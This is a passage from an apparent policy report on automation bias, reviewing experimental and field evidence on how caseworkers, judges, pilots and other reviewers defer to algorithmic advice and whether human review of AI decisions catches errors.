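Other universities still use Turnitin's detector. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, describes a student whose hearing lasted about five minutes. The panel asked one question and told the student, "I know as well as they do how unreliable the detection technology is." The university dropped the case a week later. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking students to explain their work. If a university does this before accusing a student, someone who is falsely flagged has a conversation instead of a hearing.

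### What US states and districts evaluate

American states have written many rules for AI in schools but have measured little. *What a Year of Generative AI in Real Classrooms Is Teaching Us* (Bronson, 2026) reports that by March 2026, legislators in 31 states were considering more than 130 bills on AI in education, and at least 28 states had published guidance. Digital Promise, an education non-profit, examined how 32 states and Puerto Rico evaluate AI tools, and most were at the earliest of three stages, according to Tech & Learning's *Most States Are Not Evaluating AI in Schools, Says New Report*. Colorado and Louisiana had gone further. Colorado tracks who uses AI tools and how different groups of pupils get on, and Louisiana tracks pupils' progress and the tools' effectiveness. In late September, *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (Gaines, 2026) still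 described research on how AI can help students as "extremely limited".

Better evidence is coming. Accelerate, the organisation Bronson works for, is funding ten projects that use AI tools in real classrooms, and nine of them include comparison groups. In July she expected results on learning later in the year. The early data mainly showed how little some pupils used the tools. In one North Carolina district, 98.5% of eligible pupils registered for a literacy tool but only 28% used it.

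These evaluations measure whether pupils use AI tools and learn more with them. A tool could do well in them even if it marks strong essays too low, because a pupil can learn from feedback that comes with the wrong grade. Texas measures marking directly for its state tests. Its 2024 study used exact agreement, weighted kappa and the difference in average marks. A teacher who uses a chatbot to grade classwork usually has no such figures for her own pupils.

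## Automation bias: definition and experimental evidence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, instead of checking other evidence. It makes people worse at catching the system's mistakes. A teacher who doesn't know how often her chatbot marks work wrongly has to catch its mistakes herself, and caseworkers and judges are often in the same position.

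Suppose a man who has lost his job claims help with his rent. Software processes his forty-page file, reports that he still has a job and recommends refusing the claim, but the file includes a letter from his former employer showing that he was dismissed in March. If the caseworker refuses the claim without weighing that letter, she makes an error of commission, which means following wrong advice. The file also contains a hospital letter that entitles him to a higher rate. If she misses it because the software didn't flag it, she makes an error of omission.

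Errors of omission are harder for an agency to find, because it can count how often staff accept a recommendation but has no list of what its software failed to flag.

### Trust, complacency, anchoring and selective adherence

Relying on software becomes a bias when the reliance goes further than the evidence warrants, or when the user ignores contrary evidence that she could easily have checked. If the agency has compared the software's employment check with payroll records and found one mistake in 500, the caseworker can reasonably accept the result and spend her time on other parts of the claim, even though she will occasionally refuse someone wrongly.

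Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, whereas automation bias affects the decisions themselves. After months without trouble, and with thirty other claims waiting, the caseworker stops opening the letters. She is complacent even if the software gets every claim right that week.

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to the first figure or opinion encountered. Suppose the software estimates that the agency has overpaid the man by £3,000. The caseworker would have said £1,000 from the file alone, but she settles on £2,000 after seeing the estimate. The estimate has doubled the man's debt, even though she read the evidence and disagreed with the software. A colleague's guess could have had the same effect.

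Selective adherence means following the software's advice mainly when it agrees with what the user already believes. For example, a caseworker accepts the software's advice to refuse a claim from a man she suspects of avoiding work. When it gives the same advice about an elderly widow, she reads the file and overrules it. Her supervisor sees a reassuring number of overrides, but only some claimants benefit from her checking.

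A single mistake can't establish automation bias. The caseworker might have missed the hospital letter without the software too, because forty pages is a lot to read. To test for the bias, researchers have to compare people who have an automated aid with people who don't, on the same task.

### The flight simulator experiment

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of people working with and without a computer aid. Eighty students each flew a simple simulator for eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on this research,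 the experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid was right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong (6) | 2.1 | about 6* |
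| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

\* Calculated from the other figures.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce and followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Students without it missed 3% of the same events. Only one student with the aid followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. These students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so an exaggerated belief in its accuracy can't explain their errors.

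Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) argued that the gap between the two groups should cause alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall. When the aid was right, they gained about one correct response for every eight events, and when it failed, they lost about one for every two. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed on about 20 events in 100 instead of 12, assuming the students still trusted it as much. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in a benefits office some errors are usually worse than others.

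### Where attention goes

Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both sets of studies and proposed a single explanation based on attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges rarely did. A caseworker has much the same problem when a ringing telephone competes for her attention with software that has been right all morning.

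Her attention can fail at several points. She may never open page 31. She may read the employer's letter but assume that the software has better information, or she may look at the letter without taking in what it means. A log of the pages she opened would show only the first of these failures.

Asking people afterwards to explain their decisions may not help much. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulated computerised cockpit and found that when the pilots described their decisions, they tended to remember cues that had not been there.

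### Wrong advice about criminal cases

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, used a task closer to the work of a court than watching gauges. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases to read, each with seven witness statements that pointed either to guilt or to innocence. An invented AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the last. Half the participants saw the rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other half judged first and saw the rating afterwards.

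On the last case, where the rating was wrong, 66% of people who judged before seeing it were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. Correct ratings helped on the other two cases, where 63% of people who saw the ratings first judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first.

When the group that had judged first then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the correct answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group.

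When shown the wrong rating, 25 of the 150 participants adopted it and 58 gave the correct answer, so the remaining 67 chose "medium". The AI's mistake made people unsure more often than it made them obedient, so anchoring describes most of the effect better than blind deference does, though a move from low to medium can still harm an innocent defendant.

In a second, preregistered experiment, 260 Spanish speakers rated the probability of guilt in nine clearer cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI rated guilt as likely, people who had seen the AI's rating put the probability at 28 on average, compared with 18 among those who hadn't. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI rated it as unlikely, the averages were 71 for those who had seen the rating and 80 for those who hadn't. Correct ratings made no significant difference this time. The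 participants in both experiments were members of the public with nothing at stake, so professionals may react differently.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin studied people with some professional training: 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education who had taken the same test for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an earlier study in nine countries.

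In the easier trials with AI advice, civilians switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. These percentages include trials where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, civilians followed it about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Training may explain the cadets' better results, but so may their skill at the task or the year they were tested. The cadets got 77% of the practice questions right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap in results, but the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI became much more familiar in between. The study also did not test for errors of omission, because participants always answered before seeing any advice.

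According to the paper, both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, since it covers about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice. It is therefore weak evidence that people distrust algorithms.

### Advice that confirms a suspicion

Neither the cadets nor the civilians changed their answers significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst. *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision-making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports a similar result from three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

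Members of the Dutch public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, a pattern called selective adherence, but the 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment did not. The researchers suspected that the civil servants were more careful because they took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. In an experiment by Green and Chen, cited by Agudo and colleagues, participants agreed with a risk score more when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

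Selective adherence can lead to unfair outcomes even when the tool itself is fair. In an invented example, software wrongly flags ten honest claimants in each of two equally large groups. Caseworkers clear eight of the ten in the group they trust, but only two in the group they distrust. As a result, eight honest people in the distrusted group lose their benefits, compared with two in the other.

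### Risk scores in court

Judges who see a risk score before deciding on bail seem to defer much less than these experiments suggest. The best evidence is the randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, mentioned earlier. Soon after an arrest, a court commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Staff gave the commissioner the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even, which made the two groups of cases comparable (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

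Staff calculated the recommendation in every case, so researchers could see how often commissioners agreed with advice they had never received. The table uses interim results for 1,891 cases from Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
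| Release on a promise, against advice to require cash | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash required, against advice to release on a promise | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All releases on a promise | 74.8% | 74.4% |

Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it by only 5.6 percentage points. Some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, so the overall rate of release hardly changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the agreement rate for judges who saw the score, but this appears to be the rate for judges who didn't see it.

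Without the first column, the 75.5% would look like heavy reliance on the score. A figure from Catalonia lacks this comparison. Officials there disagree with RisCanvi, a score for prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, according to research that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, so the officials may well defer too much. But we can't tell from the 3.2% what they would have decided on their own.

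The final results from Dane County show that the score did influence commissioners in some cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, commissioners released 45% on a promise when they saw the score and 58% when they didn't. Yet 28% of all arrested people committed a new crime when the commissioner had the score and 27% when the commissioner didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

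Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the score predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County, and bail did little to change that behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently depending on the commissioner's decision, so even a perfect score could have achieved little there. Commissioners who overruled the recommendation were often right. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following it every time would have produced more mistakes than the commissioners made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble.

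Studies elsewhere point in a similar direction, though most are weaker. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 22 observational studies that linked risk scores to lower odds of incarceration, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, a sentencing score influenced judges less over time. They departed from it to be more lenient to people who were married or employed and to give longer sentences to black people, which may be a form of selective adherence. A study of 62 judges found that some improved on the algorithm's recommendations. These judges gave more weight to violent charges and aggravating circumstances, while the less successful judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

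Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. That is a fair reading of the evidence on a few mostly simple scores, nearly all of them American. We can infer little from it about software that summarises the evidence in a case as well as recommending a decision.

### Why the laboratory and the courtroom differ

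The results are more similar than they first appear. In Dane County, commissioners decided against the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when they didn't see it and 24.5% when they did. The net effect of seeing it was to reverse nearly one in five of the decisions that would have gone against it, though with only 1,891 cases that estimate is rough. In the Spanish experiment, one in six people adopted the AI's wrong verdict, and the civilians in the aircraft test followed wrong advice 18% of the time. These rates measure different things, but none of them suggests that people usually obey a machine.

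Laboratory studies also concentrate on the cases where the advice is wrong, whereas a field trial averages over all cases. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and its wrong advice reduces correct judgements in those cases by the 29 percentage points found in the first Spanish experiment, overall accuracy falls by about 1.5 points. The benefits of the tool's good advice may offset even that small loss. With 1,891 cases, researchers can distinguish a difference in new crimes from chance only if it is at least about four points. A trial can therefore find no effect even when wrong advice seriously harms a few people.

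The circumstances also differ. The cadets worked from a picture and had a few seconds, while a commissioner in Dane County had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the arrested person's job and family. Both lawyers could also see the recommendation and argue against it.

Our caseworker is in some ways closer to the cadets. She may have a few minutes for each claim, nobody argues the claimant's side, and the software's summary may be all she reads. A judge who uses a language model to prepare a case could be in a similar position if she doesn't read the file. These similarities are a reason for concern, but no trial described here has measured how far either of them would defer.

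### What makes the bias stronger or weaker

There is fairly good evidence that people are more likely to accept an AI system's mistakes when correcting them takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. This was a single experiment on an annotation task, but it was large, and many offices impose similar extra work. In Catalonia, for example, an official who wants to change a RisCanvi rating needs a second person's approval.

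Workload probably has a similar effect. Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency to doing several tasks at once. But much of the research it covers is about people monitoring equipment, so the findings apply to caseworkers only by analogy.

Several experiments found that people judge better before they see wrong advice than afterwards, but results are mixed on whether judging first improves the final decision. Agudo and colleagues cite two studies in which it did, one on predicting how defendants would behave before trial and the other on identifying the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. In their own experiments, the advantage disappeared once people saw the AI's rating. An office that asks staff to record their own view first will at least have evidence of how often they changed it after seeing the software's advice.

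The evidence for making people answerable for their decisions is weaker. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots that they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. If this holds in a benefits office, training could help the caseworker question a wrong refusal but not notice the hospital letter.

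*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for security flaws in software, summarises earlier research on how explanations affect people's reliance on AI. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If the software refuses the claim and cites the February payslip on page 12, the caseworker can look at the date and see the mistake. If it produces three fluent paragraphs about the claimant's employment history, she may feel she understands the case without having checked anything.

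Language models write such paragraphs easily, but the randomised evidence on them so far comes from participants who, unlike officials, did not have to decide someone else's case. The two experiments described earlier, with shoppers and people searching the web, found that AI summaries shifted opinions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested.

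The same report describes a possible longer-term loss of skill. In one clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. If caseworkers lose skill in the same way, they will make more errors of omission, because they have to notice for themselves whatever the software leaves out.

A good track record can strengthen the bias too. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software can still be worth having, but it may prevent fewer wrong decisions than an agency expects. Suppose an old tool is wrong on 10 of every 100 claims and caseworkers catch six of those mistakes, so four reach claimants. A new tool is wrong on two, but caseworkers trust it more and catch only one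 mistake in ten. An average of 1.8 mistakes per 100 claims now reach claimants, more than twice the 0.8 the agency would expect if it assumed that caseworkers would still catch 60%.

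## Whether human review makes early delegation safe

When critics question a tool's reliability, institutions often answer that a person will check its output. The VA said this about its contract list, Medicare requires a clinician to confirm every refusal, and Michigan kept MiDAS on condition that a person verified each finding of fraud. If the checking works, an institution can start using a tool before anyone has shown it is reliable, because most of its mistakes will never reach the public.

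The argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can tell when the output is wrong.
2. She has the time and information to find out.
3. She is free to disagree.
4. She disagrees when the system is wrong, and seldom when it is right.

### Finding errors in the time available

Even experts can miss many errors in work they know well. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. The study was small, and it doesn't show how many mistakes the doctors would have made writing the replies themselves.

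*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that general-purpose AI makes review even harder. An officer using a narrow tool for one technical task only has to judge whether the result makes sense in context. But when a language model writes the analysis, the officer has to know or work out the right analysis to find a mistake, which takes the time the tool was supposed to save. Similarly, in the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants assigned to oversee an AI grader started marking all the tests themselves and comparing the results.

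Checking an answer can be much quicker than producing one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for debt cases in which the court may rule for the creditor because the debtor never replied. Someone still has to check that the creditor's papers meet certain requirements, such as stating the right balance and address for the debtor. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, they spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and they made 62% fewer errors about the balance. These figures compare people with and without the assistant, so they don't show how many of the assistant's mistakes reviewers caught.

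A caseworker reviewing a benefit claim can check the date on a payslip in seconds, but to check whether the claimant hid income she has to read the file. Reading the file sometimes prevents harm. One participant interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who found that an AI summary of an assessment had a completely different meaning from the original. The participant said the person being assessed might not have got the right care plan if the social worker hadn't read it.

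### Freedom to disagree

Formal permission to overrule a system is of little use if overruling it takes staff too long or harms their careers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts oversight as real only if, among other conditions, staff whose managers measure how many cases they finish can override a system without harming their careers. Suppose a caseworker can accept a recommendation in one minute but needs twenty to overrule it, because she has to write a justification. If her target is forty claims a day, she will miss it if she disagrees often.

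Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that when staff must justify overriding a system, its output becomes the standard and they have to defend their own judgement against it. An agency may have good reason to ask for a justification, since an unexplained override could reflect prejudice. It could reduce the imbalance by also asking for a short reason whenever staff accept a recommendation.

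### How many errors remain

Suppose a tool handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500. Reviewers who catch 40% of these errors correct 200 and leave 300. But if they also overturn 1% of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 95 errors, and 395 people get a wrong decision. Review then reduces the number of errors by about a fifth instead of two-fifths.

The table also shows what the same reviewers would do with a better tool, one that is wrong in only 1% of cases.

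| | Tool's errors that remain | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 5% wrong, no review | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Reviewers catch 40% of errors | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| They also overturn 1% of correct outputs | 300 | 95 | 395 |
| Tool 1% wrong, no review | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Tool 1% wrong, same reviewers | 60 | 99 | 159 |

With the better tool, the reviewers do more harm than good. Review reduces the number of errors only if

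tool's error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − tool's error rate) × share of correct outputs overturned

For these reviewers, the benefit and harm of review are equal when the tool is wrong in about 2.4% of cases. An agency that doesn't know its tool's error rate therefore can't tell whether its reviewers are helping, so it can't use review as a substitute for measuring that rate.

At ten minutes a case, these reviewers spend about 1,670 hours to prevent a net 105 errors with the first tool, or about 16 hours per error. That is worthwhile if each error would stop a family's income, but hard to justify for marks on practice essays. The errors that reviewers catch may be the worst ones, since a zero for an essay that deserves six out of seven is easy to notice. If staff working without the tool would get 800 cases wrong, 395 errors is a large improvement, but the agency has to measure both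 figures to know this.

Reviewers who look only at what the software flags can't correct anything it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to flag likely errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. In a scenario where reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged, 24 jurisdictions reached the study's target when ordinary review continued alongside the AI, but 17 did when reviewers checked only flagged cases. These are modelled results, but an agency that cuts its ordinary checks to pay for AI should expect a similar loss.

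### Green's case against relying on review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) studied 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require.

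An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve everything. EU law gives people a right to human intervention, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that the law offers no guidance on how to judge the quality of that review. Giving reviewers discretion to reject the algorithm's output does not reliably help either. Green cites research on police in London, who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were, and on US judges, who often overrode recommendations to release people, which kept more people in jail. Policies that call for meaningful oversight often suggest explaining the algorithm's output, but explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

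Green attributes these failures to staff being poorly suited to the job of reviewing. An agency usually adopts a system because it outperforms the staff in some way, then asks the same staff to catch the system's mistakes. He argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Green's other objection is that promising human review makes faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores, which estimate the risk of reoffending, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries about its accuracy remain. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* supports Green's objection, reporting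 strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI but only limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks.

The promise of review can also shift blame to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Such a tool could still produce useful leads, but only if investigators were extremely good at rejecting false ones. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. Even if detectives rejected 95% of those and kept all four correct matches, more than half of the remaining suspects would be innocent. The officers should have investigated properly, but their superiors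 chose to give them a tool that required almost perfect checking.

Green may be too pessimistic about experts. Commissioners in Dane County were often right to overrule the risk score, and Green cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. But the doctors who missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts were experts too. Green's policy argument depends only on the weaker claim that an agency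 can't assume its reviewers will succeed.

### Evidence before adoption

Green would make agencies justify both the tool and the review before they adopt either. An agency would first have to show in a written report that an algorithm should be used in the decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how well the tool has performed in rigorous tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, software can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the remaining cases, people keep the decision unless research shows that the algorithm improves it.

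The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the tool. Green suggests running quick experiments with members of the public to find problems, then experimenting with the practitioners who will use the tool, and then continuing to monitor their overrides. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could start using the tool. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

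In this proposal, Green argued that algorithms suit decisions based on fixed rules because they can't adapt to individual circumstances. Language models can take account of facts that nobody anticipated, so the line between decisions that suit algorithms and those that don't is less clear than it was in 2022. His demand for evidence doesn't depend on that line, but gathering evidence takes time, which matters where people already wait months for a decision.

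### Judging before seeing the output

Some agencies may be able to improve review through cognitive forcing, which interrupts automatic acceptance of the AI's suggestions. For instance, people may have to wait for a suggestion or commit to their own answer before seeing it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested this method on 199 online participants who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient.

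| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did far better on them. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% on meals where the AI was right, so people also rejected some good advice. People found the system more complex with forcing, too. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, and busy staff may look for ways to avoid them.

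The effect doesn't carry over to every task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three kinds of cognitive forcing reduced bias. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

### Prompts to look for counter-evidence

Telling people to think harder has had mixed results. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) randomly assigned some medical professionals to use a debiasing exercise while diagnosing difficult cases. The exercise did not improve their accuracy, although they believed it worked. The study did not involve AI, but it suggests that staff's belief in a remedy is poor evidence that it works.

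In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found in experiments with medical tasks that stressing an AI's risk of error protected people better than stressing its accuracy. An agency could apply this at no cost by telling staff that a tool gets one case in twenty wrong instead of calling it 95% accurate.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a user follows the system without looking at contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which she has seen the evidence and defers anyway. They propose tools that deliberately slow the user down. A "Reflection Machine" asks her questions before she acts. For example, it might ask the caseworker from the previous section which document shows that the claimant still has a job. A "defeater" warns that the output may be wrong. It either points out a possible problem with the data, such as that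 the latest payslip is from February, or presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as the former employer's letter.

This proposal is philosophical and doesn't include a trial of how many errors such tools prevent. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that the tools don't suit decisions that take seconds, that answering the questions could become routine, and that staff may ignore defeaters if there are too many. Also, if the software fails to detect the hospital letter, it can't display the letter as a defeater, and the lack of a warning may reassure the caseworker.

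### Planted errors and lighter caseloads

An agency can measure its reviewers by planting files with known errors among the real ones and removing them before any decision takes effect. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 28% and 54%. With 200 planted errors and the same 40% caught, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. Planting files with agreed correct outputs would also show how often reviewers overturn good decisions. Planted errors add reviewing time, and they are useful only if they resemble the mistakes the tool makes. They may also keep reviewers alert, though this is less certain than their value as a measurement.

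Knowing what share of errors reviewers catch would also let managers reward accuracy instead of speed. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Skitka and others in which people made fewer errors of both omission and commission when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when held accountable for tracking a target, a different part of the task.

The evidence that lighter caseloads would improve human review is indirect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous, perhaps because the effect depends on the task. Giving every reviewer twice as long would also double the cost of review.

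A cheaper option is to check fewer cases more thoroughly. Some participants in the AI grading workshops proposed concentrating on tests with zero or full marks, unusual answers, and students whom the AI had failed. In the earlier example, reviewers could spend 40 minutes on each of 2,500 cases in the time they spent on all 10,000. Suppose those 2,500 contain 300 of the tool's 500 errors, and reviewers catch 80% of them while still overturning 1% of correct outputs. They correct 240 errors and add 22, leaving 282 wrong decisions instead of 395. This works only if the agency can predict which cases are likely to contain errors, so it should also check a random sample of the rest to test its predictions.

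A second AI system could read every file at little cost, but it may miss the same things as the first. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that language models checking AI-written clinical notes were especially poor at noticing what the notes left out. Five kinds of fix, including changes to the prompt and extra votes, did not make them reliable enough to use on individual notes. The doctors in Biro's study caught few errors, but they caught omissions about as often as other mistakes.

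### Judges as overseers

The EU's AI Act requires courts that use high-risk decision support systems to assign oversight of those systems to competent, trained people with the necessary authority and support. A court might give this job to the judges who use the system. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, examined the skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to the job, concluded that it is "too big" for them alone, and proposed involving them in another way.

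Judges who review an AI assistant's work one case at a time cannot detect a slight bias in it, even though they are independent and used to weighing doubtful evidence. If the assistant leaves out weaknesses in the prosecution's evidence slightly more often than weaknesses in the defence's, someone has to compare hundreds of files to find out. Judges may also overrule the same system in different ways, and AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making* warns that this could cancel out any gain in consistency.

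*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) recommends dedicated oversight bodies because judges may not fully control the systems they use. These bodies could test each new version and compare outcomes across courts, while judges remained responsible for their own cases. They would need access to case files, and their members would have to avoid influencing judges' decisions, which is a constitutional difficulty.

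The Act also names automation bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness is unlikely to be enough, because in the flight simulator research, teaching people about the bias did not reduce their errors of omission.

### Accountability and a route of appeal

Human review can be worth keeping even if it catches few errors. Someone who has lost her benefits can ask a named official for the reasons, and that official can change the decision. Without that official, she may have nobody who can explain the decision, a situation the SCHUFA ruling was meant to prevent.

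People may also have an interest in a human decision for its own sake. *AI in the Courtroom* argues that the right to a fair trial, read in the light of human dignity, strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the process. It lists the risks of judicial AI as including the loss of a chance to be heard and the absence of human judgement or empathy. A more accurate model would not remove those risks.

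But a signature alone provides none of this. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an official who makes a serious decision owes the person affected reasons specific to her case, and that "the system is usually right" is not enough. An official who hasn't read the file can't give such reasons. Green's point about blame still applies, since an agency can discipline a caseworker for one bad decision without asking who chose the software. The caseworker should answer for how she handled the claim, and the head of the agency should answer for the evidence used to justify the tool.

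A right of appeal protects only the people who use it, and many people Michigan wrongly accused of fraud never appealed. Even a successful appeal may come too late, so an agency that relies on appeals should keep paying claimants until a person has heard their case. Whoever hears the appeal should also read the file before seeing the software's recommendation, which may otherwise sway them too.

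## How to design an adoption gate

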